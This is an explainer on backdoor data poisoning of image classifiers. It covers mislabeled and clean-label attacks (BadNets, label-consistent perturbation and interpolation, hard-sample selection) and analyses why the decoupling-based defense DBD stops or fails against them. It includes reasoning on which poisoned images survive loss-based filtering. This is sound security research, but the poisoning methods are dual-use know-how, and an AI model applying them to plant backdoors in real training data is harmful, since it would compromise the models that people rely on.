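# Clean-label backdoor attacks against defenses that discard training labels

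## Backdoor poisoning and the defense that first trains without labels

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behavior that makes the model output a chosen class, the target class, whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The trigger may be a small square in a corner or a faint texture over the whole picture. The model works normally on images without it. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by putting altered images in its training data, a method called data poisoning. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that large datasets are expensive to collect and curate, so developers commonly take training images from untrusted sources.

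The simplest backdoor poison has wrong labels. Some defenses exploit this by training the network's internal features without labels, then discarding the labels that look suspicious. Clean-label attacks avoid wrong labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Whether such poison gets past these defenses depends on the kind of attack and on how the defense uses labels when it reintroduces them.

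### Mislabeled and clean-label poison

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs, added copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labeled those copies as speed-limit signs. A model trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

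The altered stop signs are mislabeled poison (also called dirty-label or poison-label), which means triggered images from another class that are relabeled as the target class. Anyone who looks at such an image can see that the label is wrong, and a crude filter can find some of these images too. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were mislabeled poison. They ranked the images by loss, which is high when the classifier gives the stated label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

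In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels. If the target class is "bird", the attacker alters only pictures of birds. Simply stamping a trigger on these pictures hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class exceeded a 50% success rate, even at 25% poisoning, the highest level they tested. The model can recognize a bird by its ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Clean-label attacks that work therefore make further changes to the image or the trigger, and these changes vary considerably between attacks.

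### The threat model and the two measures

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They designed it for a user who trains a model on data from a third party. The attacker can change any images and labels in the training set, but not the network's structure, the loss function or any other part of the training. (In *BadNets* the attacker had more power, because the victim outsourced the training to the attacker.) The defender controls the whole training process but lacks the set of known clean images that many other defenses require.

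In their main tests, Huang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the defense. Turner and colleagues generally gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training procedure, but their attacker had no access to the training run and had to craft the poison on a separate model, called a surrogate model.

Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues write them as

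$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\left[\,C(G(x))=y_t \mid y\neq y_t\,\right],\qquad \mathrm{BA}=\Pr\left[\,C(x)=y\,\right],$$

where $x$ is a test image with true class $y$, $C$ is the trained classifier, $G$ adds the trigger and $y_t$ is the target class. A defender wants a low ASR and a high BA.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits the condition $y\neq y_t$ from its ASR formula and counts every triggered image. With ten equally large classes, an accurate model without any backdoor would then score close to 10%, because it correctly classifies the target class's own images. An ASR of 10% can thus mean no success for the attacker under the survey's definition but partial success under the definition that includes the condition.

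### Stage 1: features without labels

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features, and a final layer, which turns that vector into a probability for each class. Ordinary supervised training uses the labels to adjust both parts at once. Huang and colleagues observed that after this training, poisoned images form their own cluster in feature space, whereas after training without labels they lie close to images of their true class. They concluded that joint training with labels is the main reason the trigger becomes tied to the target class, and they split the training into three stages.

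In stage 1 the defender strips the labels from all training images and trains the feature extractor by self-supervised learning, in which the images themselves supply the task. The method is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). From a batch of $N$ images SimCLR makes $2N$ altered views, two per image, each with a random crop, a random change of color and a random blur. The feature extractor turns each view into features, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns the features into a vector $z$. Training pulls the two views of one image together and pushes them away from the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ the loss is

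$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which depends only on the angle between them. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction compares the similarity between $i$ and its true partner with the similarity between $i$ and all the other views, and the loss falls as the true partner becomes more similar to $i$ relative to the rest. In DBD's setting a batch holds 512 images, so each view has one true partner and 1,022 wrong ones. The formula uses no labels. After training, the defender discards the projection head and keeps the extractor.

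The random alterations determine what the extractor learns. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photograph tend to share a color distribution, which is enough on its own to tell images apart. They suspected that a network would match views by color and learn little about what the pictures show, so they added random color changes. Huang and colleagues rely on the same alterations to damage the trigger before the extractor can learn it.

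The DBD paper estimates that SimCLR needs about four times the computation of supervised training. To save time, it trains the extractor for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, although the run used to examine the feature space lasted 1,000. Two later papers, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), both give 1,000 epochs for DBD. Different papers may therefore report DBD results from rather different extractors.

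### Stage 2: all labels return, and the loss sorts them

The defender now freezes the extractor and trains only the final layer, for 10 epochs, on the whole training set with all its labels, including the false ones. A stop sign relabeled as a speed limit should by now have the features of a stop sign, so its label conflicts with those of the correctly labeled stop signs near it, and its loss tends to stay high. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes this as a difference in speed, with the final layer learning benign samples faster than poisoned ones.

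The defender then splits the training images by loss and trusts the 50% with the lowest values, which Huang and colleagues call the high-credible samples. They chose symmetric cross-entropy, a variant meant for data with wrong labels, because it widens the gap in loss between poisoned and benign images.

Huang and colleagues wanted a trusted half with as little poison as possible, even if some images were sorted incorrectly, and they achieved this for mislabeled attacks. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 5% of them, or 2,500. The trusted half of 25,000 images contained 8 poisoned images under BadNets, 6 under Blended and 38 under WaNet, all of which are mislabeled attacks. The defender can change the 50% share. A larger share supplies more labels for the next stage but also lets in more poison, and Huang and colleagues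 warn that a very large share can create the backdoor again.

A defender could stop here, with a frozen extractor and a trained final layer. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, this would give a low ASR of 5.12%, but benign accuracy would be only 82.34%, about 12 points below that of a model trained in the usual way. Stage 3 is partly meant to recover this accuracy.

### Stage 3: the trusted labels train the whole network

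The defender deletes the labels of the less credible half but keeps the images. The defender then trains the whole network, including the extractor, with semi-supervised learning, which uses labeled and unlabeled images together. DBD uses *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) for this step.

MixMatch begins by guessing a label for each unlabeled image. It makes several randomly altered copies (two, in the setting of Berthelot and colleagues), averages the model's predictions for them, and sharpens the average $p$ so that the leading class gains weight:

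$$\mathrm{Sharpen}(p,T)_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

DBD uses $T=0.5$, which turns an average prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog into about 69% cat and 31% dog. The model produces this soft guess without directly using the label that the attacker supplied.

MixMatch then blends images in pairs, and their labels in the same proportion. The partners come from a shuffled pool of labeled and unlabeled images, so a labeled image may take on some of an unlabeled one, but at least half of each blend comes from the image that started it. The total loss has two terms,

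$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{X}}+\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{U}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{X}}$ is the cross-entropy between predictions and labels on the labeled examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the squared difference between predictions and guessed labels on the unlabeled examples, and $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ is its weight. Huang and colleagues set this weight to 15 on CIFAR-10 and trained for 190 epochs.

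After every epoch, the defender recomputes the losses and selects a new high-credible set, replacing the initial split from stage 2. An image can therefore lose its label in one round and get it back in a later one. Fine-tuning also keeps changing the model that ranks the images, whose extractor is no longer frozen.

DBD trains without labels only in stage 1. Stage 2 uses every label to train the final layer, and stage 3 uses the trusted labels to train the entire network, including the extractor that stage 1 had shielded from labels. This does little harm with mislabeled poison as long as the sorting works, because nearly all the poisoned images have lost their labels by stage 3. When a poisoned image has a correct label, the sorting has much less evidence for detecting it. If the image stays in the trusted half, the network trains on the trigger and the target label together, much as it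 would in ordinary training.

### Results on mislabeled attacks in 2022

Huang and colleagues tested DBD with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, against three mislabeled attacks. For BadNets they used a square of two by two pixels. Blended mixes a faint picture, in this case of Hello Kitty, into the whole image at 10% strength, and WaNet bends the image slightly, so that the distortion itself is the trigger. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these figures, in percent:

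| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | BA, no defense | BA, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.96 | 94.92 | 92.41 |
| Blended | 98.25 | 1.73 | 94.14 | 92.18 |
| WaNet | 98.64 | 0.39 | 94.29 | 91.20 |

DBD lowered benign accuracy by 2 to 3 points, slightly more than the "less than 2%" that Huang and colleagues claim in their text. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the ASR stayed below 0.4% for all three attacks and benign accuracy hardly changed. DBD also remained effective when they raised the poisoning rate to 20%.

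To isolate the contribution of stage 1, they replaced the self-supervised extractor with one trained on labels in the usual way and left the rest of DBD unchanged. The ASR rose back to 100% for BadNets, 99.93% for Blended and 98.40% for WaNet. The sorting and fine-tuning therefore did not stop even mislabeled poison when the extractor had already learned the trigger. Replacing SimCLR with another self-supervised method, MoCo-V2 or BYOL, made little difference, and the ASR never exceeded 1.30% on these attacks.

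Huang and colleagues tested only one clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, and reported an ASR below 0.5% for it as well.

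## What removing labels does to mislabeled and to correctly labeled poison

Four claims, which build on one another, explain DBD's success against mislabeled poison. Huang and colleagues argue for the first three directly, and the fourth follows from their use of MixMatch.

1. Features learned without labels ignore the trigger.
2. A poisoned image therefore lies near images of its true class in feature space.
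3. Its label then looks wrong, so its loss is high and the defender deletes the label.
4. Once the label is gone, the model guesses the true class.

The random alterations in SimCLR are the reason to expect premise 1. A small square in a corner falls outside many of the random crops, so it often appears in only one of the two views the extractor has to match. Learning to detect it would not help with the matching. For premise 2, Huang and colleagues plotted the features with t-SNE, which maps long feature vectors to two dimensions, keeping neighbors together where possible. Such maps can distort distances, so the plots are only suggestive. The backdoor returned when they swapped in an extractor trained with labels, which is stronger evidence that the extractor matters.

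### A ship and a bird go through the three stages

An attacker whose target class is "bird" stamps a small square on two images as the trigger. The mislabeled image is a ship relabeled "bird", and the clean-label image is a bird that keeps its label.

Stage 1 does not use the labels. If the extractor ignores the square, it places the ship among the other ships and the bird among the other birds.

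In stage 2, the mislabeled ship gets a high loss. If the attacker poisons a random 5% of CIFAR-10, about 250 of its 5,000 ships are labeled "bird". A final layer that cannot detect the square cannot distinguish these from the other 4,750. In the simplest case, where every ship has the same features, the layer minimizes its loss by giving every ship a probability of 95% for "ship" and 5% for "bird". The cross-entropy loss is then $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$ for a ship labeled "bird" and $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$ for a correctly labeled one. At 20% poisoning, the two losses would be about 1.6 and 0.22, a smaller but still clear gap. The defender ranks the images by loss and deletes the ship's false label because its loss is high.

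In stage 3, MixMatch replaces the removed label with a guess. DBD's sharpening turns a prediction of 95% ship and 5% bird into about 99.7% ship. The network now trains on a picture that contains the square and has the label "ship", and on poisoned trucks and frogs labeled "truck" and "frog", so the attacker's images become evidence that the square does not mean "bird".

The bird gets through stage 2 because it has the features of a bird and the label "bird", so its loss is about as low as that of a similar bird without the square. If it enters the trusted half, the defender fine-tunes the whole network on the square and the label "bird". If it falls into the other half, the defender deletes the label, but the model predicts "bird" again because the image shows a bird. Nothing in the training set contradicts the association between the square and "bird", because the attacker put the square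 only on birds. Premises 3 and 4 no longer separate the trigger from the target class, since the image's true class is the target class.

*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) supports this point about guessed labels. It examines attacks on semi-supervised learning in which the attacker can alter only the unlabeled images, and recommends poisoning images from the target class. In its CIFAR-10 tests with 100 poisoned images, the DeHiB attack failed because the model did not label the poisoned images as the target class. The tests used semi-supervised training alone, without DBD's first two stages.

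### Protection that does not depend on the label

Abbasi and colleagues list decoupled training among the remedies for clean-label attacks, although the bird example might suggest that clean-label poison survives DBD. They say the method aims to remove the spurious correlations that these attacks exploit, but they give no test results for it there, and they warn that no single countermeasure is reliable in every case.

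Their reasoning is sound as far as it concerns the features, not the labels. If premise 1 holds, a frozen extractor protects against both kinds of poison. Huang and colleagues tested this on the label-consistent attack by stopping after stage 2, when the final layer had trained on every image with its original label. The ASR was 5.43%, compared with 99.19% without a defense. Some of that 5.43% is probably ordinary error. Benign accuracy was 81.81%, so the model misclassified about 18% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would receive about 2% of the images.

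So the defender's network had almost no backdoor at the end of stage 2, even though every poisoned image had kept its label. Once the extractor trains on the trusted labels in stage 3, how much the network learns about the square from the bird image depends on how well it already recognizes the bird.

### Why a correct label is not enough for the attacker

Target-class images with only a trigger stamped on them make weak poison because the model already recognizes them. Turner and colleagues add that training gives more weight to images on which the model does badly. We can calculate the size of this effect for a simplified final layer from the definition of cross-entropy, though neither Turner and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report this result.

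Let $s$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Let $u$ be the score that the rest of the image gives the target class, and let $w$ be the weight with which the trigger adds to that score. The target class's total score is

$$z_t=u+ws.$$

The model converts the scores of all classes into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the target class

$$p=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

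For an image whose label is the target class, the cross-entropy loss is $\ell=-\ln p$. Its derivative with respect to the score $z_t$ is $p-1$, and the derivative of $z_t$ with respect to $w$ is $s$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=-(1-p)\,s.$$

Gradient descent moves the weight against this derivative, so each triggered image increases $w$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 when the model gives the image a 99% probability of being a bird, and 70 times larger, at 0.70, when the probability is 30%.

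| Probability $p$ of the target class | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Factor, $1-p$ | Size relative to $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 70 |

A similar limit applies to the extractor's layers. The signal that training sends back through the network consists of $1-p$ for the target class and the probabilities of the other classes, which also add up to $1-p$. An easily recognized bird has a small $1-p$, so it does little to train the extractor to detect the square. The relabeled ship, with $p=0.05$ for "bird", would have a factor of 0.95 if it kept its label, which helps explain why mislabeled attacks need so few images.

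Experiments in *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) support the effect of difficulty. The attacker supplies the images of one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. The attacker runs the images through a public feature extractor trained without labels and measures each image's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbors in the class. The attacker then adds the trigger to the images with the greatest average distance and changes nothing else.

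Choosing difficult images to poison helps the attacker, but it does not guarantee a working backdoor. In a test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was trained without a defense after 5% of the target class, or 250 images, had been poisoned. Poisoning difficult images instead of randomly chosen ones raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 30.81% to 86.24% for the BadNets trigger, from 28.94% to 44.64% for Blended, and from 50.28% to 76.35% for SIG, a wave pattern over the whole image. On a traffic-sign dataset, it raised the ASR for BadNets only from 5.72% to 10.37%.

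Turner and colleagues found another reason why difficulty alone is not enough when they added random noise to the images before stamping the trigger. A little noise usually made the attack stronger, while a lot made it ineffective. They suggest that a heavily blurred or noisy image contains no strong evidence for any class, so the model need only learn a weak link to the trigger. A weak link may not be enough at test time, when the trigger has to override the clear features of a real ship or truck. The factor $1-p$ measures how strongly one image increases the trigger's weight, but not how large that weight must become.

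### The images that a loss filter removes

The loss in the table is $\ell=-\ln p$, so the factor $1-p$ equals $1-e^{-\ell}$. Ranking target-class images by loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $1-p$.

Symmetric cross-entropy, the loss that DBD uses for its sorting, does not change this order. It adds a reversed term that involves the logarithm of the zeros in the label. Implementations replace that logarithm with a fixed negative number, $-A$. With the weights that Huang and colleagues chose, the loss becomes

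$$\ell_{\mathrm{SCE}}=-0.1\ln p+A(1-p),$$

which also falls steadily as $p$ rises. The second term is simply a multiple of the factor in the gradient.

An easily recognized bird image keeps its label, but the network learns little about the trigger from it. An image that is hard to recognize would have a much larger effect, but its high loss makes it likely to lose its label. The attacker therefore needs images that the sorting model recognizes well enough for them to keep their labels, but that the network in stage 3 does not recognize well enough to classify without the trigger.

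An attacker's ranking of images to poison can closely match the defender's ranking of labels to delete. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who selected hard images in three ways. The first was to train a benign model and take the target-class images with the highest loss. The other two used the size of the gradient and the number of times the model forgot an image it had previously classified correctly. An attacker who uses the highest-loss method against DBD may be picking many of the images whose labels the defender will delete.

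The distance measure of Nguyen and colleagues has a similar drawback because it uses self-supervised features, the same general kind that DBD uses in stage 2. Their main defense tests used STRIP, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, none of which sorts training images by loss, so their high ASR is weak evidence of how the selected images would fare in DBD.

Deleting the label can also have a larger effect on a hard bird image than on an easy one. Suppose the model gives the image a 30% probability of "bird" and 70% of "frog". MixMatch sharpens this to about 16% bird and 84% frog, so the network trains on the square with a label that is mostly "frog". Premise 4 is false here because the model does not guess the true class, and this mistake helps the defender. But suppose "bird" has 30% and seven other classes have 10% each. Sharpening then raises "bird" to about 56%, which partly restores the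 attacker's label. The same $p$ can lead to opposite results, depending on whether the target class is the model's leading guess. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that an attack on unlabeled images must account for both the labels the model is likely to guess and how hard the images are to recognize.

Huang and colleagues' explanation of why their defense works against the label-consistent attack broadly fits this picture, though they give two accounts of where the poisoned images end up. In the main text, they report that these images lie close to images of their true class, which should give them a low loss. In an appendix, they say that the images scatter because the small changes the attacker makes before adding the trigger cause a network to treat them as images of other classes, which would give them a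 high loss. The second account agrees better with their count of the trusted half, which contained very few of these images.

### What the calculation leaves out

A low factor for each image does not make a large amount of poison harmless, because small gradients add up. In Huang and colleagues' test of the label-consistent attack, the attacker altered 1,250 images. If the model recognized all of them with $p=0.99$, their factors would sum to 12.5 in one pass through the data, about the same as for 18 images with $p=0.30$. Over 190 such passes, the sum would be 2,375. The true total would differ, because $p$ changes as the network learns and other images push the same weights in other directions.

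Nguyen and colleagues' results with randomly chosen images are consistent with such a build-up. The ASR of the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.81% with 250 poisoned images to 45.01% with 500 and 78.28% with 1,000. They attacked only one class, and the attack succeeded much more often than it did on most classes in the comparable test by Turner and colleagues, who used a different network. A larger random sample also contains more hard images, so the increase does not show how much the easy ones contributed. On the traffic signs, quadrupling the number of randomly chosen images raised the ASR only from 5.72% to 6.13%.

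The probability $p$ also changes after the split, when fine-tuning unfreezes the extractor. MixMatch's alterations and blends change it too, so a picture that the model recognized easily in stage 2 may become difficult in stage 3. A blended image has a mixed label, and the factor in the gradient is the target class's share of that label minus $p$. If the label is 70% bird and 30% truck and the model predicts 50% bird, the factor for bird is 0.20. An image can therefore have a low loss at the split and still have a considerable effect later.

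Re-sorting the images after every epoch can make this worse. If the network begins to learn the trigger from a few trusted images, the trigger also raises $p$ for the other poisoned birds, including hard ones that had lost their labels. Their loss falls, and more of them may regain their labels in the next round. Turner and colleagues observed the end point of such a process in ordinary training, which removes no labels. Throughout training, their poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high because the model was classifying the poisoned images mainly by the trigger.

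That measurement also shows why the sorting depends on premise 1. A model that doesn't use the square has to classify a hard-to-recognize bird by its other features, so the image gets a high loss. If the extractor has learned the square, the final layer can use it in stage 2 to predict "bird", and the image gets a low loss even if the bird is otherwise hard to recognize. The attacker then no longer has to choose between images that pass the filter and images that teach the network the trigger.

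Whether the extractor learns the trigger depends on how well the pattern withstands random alterations. Turner and colleagues found that random flips and small crops made a trigger in one corner almost useless in ordinary training, but a trigger repeated in all four corners worked better with these alterations than without them. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* similarly recommends a repetitive pattern that spans the whole image, so that any part of it can install the backdoor. Such a pattern can appear in both of SimCLR's views and may help the extractor match them without labels.

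## Label-consistent attacks and their conflicting test results

Published results for DBD against the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues conflict. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured ASRs of at most 0.46%, while *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports 100%. Huang and colleagues' explanation for DBD's success depends on what the attacker does to the images before adding the trigger.

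### Two ways to make an image hard to recognize

The attacker takes images of the target class, makes each one harder for a network to classify, and then stamps the trigger on it. The change must be small enough that a person would still agree with the label.

In the main version, the change is an adversarial perturbation, a small adjustment of the pixel values that an optimizer chooses to make a classifier fail. Attackers normally apply such perturbations to images that a finished model has to classify. Turner and colleagues apply them to training images instead. The attacker trains a surrogate model with parameters $\theta$ and looks for

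$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}(x',y,\theta).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's loss. The attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that gives the highest loss while keeping the size of the change within $\varepsilon$. With $p=\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The attacker does this with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the limit whenever the change is too large. Turner and colleagues took 100 steps of $0.015\,\varepsilon$ each.

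The formula lowers the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct class, without targeting a particular wrong one. The surrogate may therefore classify a perturbed bird as a frog or an airplane. Turner and colleagues chose a surrogate trained on perturbed images, which makes it resistant to small perturbations. Changes that fool such a model are more likely to contain visible features of another class.

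The other version uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ into an image. The attacker searches for a vector $z_1$ that reproduces the bird as closely as possible and a vector $z_2$ that does the same for an image from another class, such as a frog. The poisoned image comes from a point between them:

$$x=G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1+\tau\,z_2\big).$$

At $\tau=0$ the result is an approximate copy of the bird, and at $\tau=1$ an approximate copy of the frog. (Turner and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, but the order given here fits their example pictures and the small $\tau$ they settled on.)

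### Results without a defense

On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues poisoned between 20 and all 5,000 images of one class at a time. Larger changes to the images made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. They chose $\tau=0.2$ for interpolation and $\varepsilon=300$ with $p=2$ for perturbations, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. At these settings, every image they inspected still matched its label. A change of 300 is about 5.4 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

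With this perturbation, 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the dataset, were enough for an ASR above 50% on half of the classes. Adding the trigger to unaltered images was ineffective with fewer than 300 images and hardly worked even with 1,250. The attack had no apparent effect on accuracy on images without the trigger, except when all 5,000 images of a class were poisoned. The model then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every test image of that class that lacked it.

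Perturbation worked better than interpolation, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed large changes. They suspect that interpolated images have the same weakness as very noisy ones, because the images are blurry and the network can fit them with only a weak link to the trigger. A perturbed bird contains features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. Interpolation can still succeed. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a different defense, reproduced the interpolation attack with 25% of the target class poisoned. Before applying the defense, it reached an ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes.

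The attacker does not need to know the victim's network. Turner and colleagues also crafted perturbations using a surrogate model with a quite different architecture, trained on a different dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but still worked clearly better than adding a trigger to unaltered images.

The trigger can also be faint. With its strength lowered from 255 to 16, copies in all four corners, and random flips and crops during training, the attack needed at least 300 images. But the attacker can still use the full-strength trigger at test time, which raised the ASR to almost 100% for every model on which the faint trigger's ASR had exceeded 20%. An ASR measured with a faint trigger can therefore understate the danger considerably.

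### The tests by DBD's designers

Huang and colleagues used the perturbation version with $p=\infty$ and a limit of 16 or 32 on each pixel value. Both limits are looser than the original one. A change of 16 in all 3,072 values has a size of about 887 under $p=2$, almost three times the 300 of Turner and colleagues. The target class was number 3, "cat", and the trigger was the two-by-two square from their BadNets tests. They obtained these figures, in percent:

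| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Poisoned cats | ASR, no defense | ASR, DBD | BA, no defense | BA, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 92.20 | 0.46 | 95.34 | 91.88 |
| 16 | 1,250 | 99.33 | 0.01 | 94.90 | 89.67 |
| 32 | 300 | 97.69 | 0.15 | 94.94 | 90.04 |
| 32 | 1,250 | 99.19 | 0.34 | 94.82 | 91.45 |

An ASR of 0.01% is one image out of the 9,000 test images from other classes. DBD lowered benign accuracy by 3.4 to 5.2 points, more than it did against the mislabeled attacks. The low ASR did not depend on SimCLR or symmetric cross-entropy. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL gave 0.19% and 0.17%, respectively, in the last of the four settings. Replacing symmetric cross-entropy with either of two other losses designed for wrong labels gave 0.15% and 0.14%.

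The attack success rates without a defense are surprisingly high, given that training included the random flips and crops that had made a one-corner trigger almost useless for Turner and colleagues. The larger perturbations that Huang and colleagues used may explain this, because a model relies more on the trigger when the rest of the image is harder to recognize.

They also took DBD apart to see which pieces it needs, using 1,250 poisoned cats and the limit of 32:

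| Version | ASR (%) | BA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.19 | 94.82 |
| DBD, but with an extractor trained on labels | 98.50 | 90.70 |
| Frozen self-supervised extractor, final layer trained on all labels with cross-entropy | 5.87 | 82.08 |
| Frozen self-supervised extractor, final layer trained on all labels with symmetric cross-entropy, then tuned on the trusted half | 1.44 | 77.44 |
| Full DBD | 0.34 | 91.45 |

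The versions with 98.50% and 0.34% differ only in how the defender trained the extractor in stage 1. As with mislabeled poison, sorting and semi-supervised fine-tuning did not help when the features already contained the trigger, and the frozen self-supervised features provided most of the protection on their own.

The test does not show what stage 3 does when many poisoned cats keep their labels, because the loss-based split had already removed nearly all of those labels.

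### Do perturbed cats resemble other classes?

The split is meant to find wrong labels, but it also removes poisoned cats correctly labeled "cat". In their appendix, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the network treating perturbed images as images of other classes, so that self-supervised training scatters the poisoned cats among dogs, frogs and birds. On this account, the change that makes the poison effective also makes its correct label look wrong.

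The ASR figures offer some support. Benign accuracy in the four tests was about 90% to 92%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the defended model would call about 1% of the images from other classes "cat" without any trigger. All four ASR values are lower than that, one of them a hundred times lower. The square seems to make the model less likely to predict "cat", which is what should happen if MixMatch guesses "dog" or "frog" for the unlabeled poisoned cats and the network then trains on the square with those labels.

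The same numbers could also arise if the final model predicts "cat" less often. DBD picks its trusted half from all classes at once, and networks often confuse CIFAR-10's cats with its dogs, so few cat images, poisoned or clean, may have a low enough loss to keep their labels. Measuring how often the model classifies untriggered images from other classes as "cat" would distinguish the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues report only ASR and benign accuracy.

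If the explanation is right, a larger perturbation should scatter the cat images more widely and strengthen the defense. Doubling the perturbation limit from 16 to 32 lowered the ASR from 0.46% to 0.15% with 300 poisoned cat images, but raised it from 0.01% to 0.34% with 1,250. Each difference amounts to about 30 test images, and Huang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, with no measure of spread over repeated runs, so these results neither support nor contradict the explanation.

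The results with the frozen extractor are also inconclusive. With all labels kept and ordinary cross-entropy, the ASR was 5.87% for the label-consistent attack and 5.20% for BadNets. These similar rates are consistent with perturbed cats behaving like mislabeled images, but equally consistent with the extractor failing to detect the square in either attack, however it represents the cats.

A more serious difficulty is that the perturbation may not transfer from the attacker's model to the defender's. The attacker computes it to fool a surrogate, while the defender trains a new extractor from scratch, without labels, on images that already contain it. The appendix can be right only if this extractor makes roughly the same mistakes as the surrogate. Turner and colleagues showed that the perturbations transfer between networks trained with labels, but they did not test self-supervised ones.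 Huang and colleagues themselves, explaining why a trigger optimized against one self-supervised extractor failed against DBD, say that such a pattern probably loses most of its effect once the defender retrains the network. If that is true of triggers, it is not obvious why perturbations would be different.

Their explanation is therefore plausible for their tests, mainly because the split removed so many of the poisoned cats. But it does not establish that perturbed images will look mislabeled under every self-supervised extractor. The random color changes and blurs in SimCLR could just as well remove part of the perturbation, and the poisoned cats would then have features similar to those of clean cats.

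### A comparison in which DBD failed

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* proposes a defense called HARVEY and compares it with DBD and three other defenses. The paper calls the label-consistent attack CLB. The comparison again uses the perturbation version, with a limit of 16 per pixel value. It covers CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (everyday objects and animals in 200 classes). WRN16-1 is a much smaller network than ResNet-18. The last column shows how many of five mislabeled attacks still had an ASR above 80% against DBD.

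| Dataset and network | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, DBD (%) | BA, DBD (%) | Mislabeled attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN16-1 | 99.87 | 100.00 | 70.16 | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.01 | 3 of 5 |
| GTSRB, WRN16-1 | 100.00 | 2.41 | 79.46 | 1 of 5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 91.99 | 2 of 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 51.62 | 5 of 5 |

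On Tiny-ImageNet, every attack reached an ASR of 100%, including plain BadNets, which relabels images and adds a visible patch. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* attributes this to the difficulty of learning benign features on that dataset, which makes the losses of benign and poisoned images overlap. Since the defense failed there even against relabeled images, not all three scores of 100% can be read as failures against correct labels.

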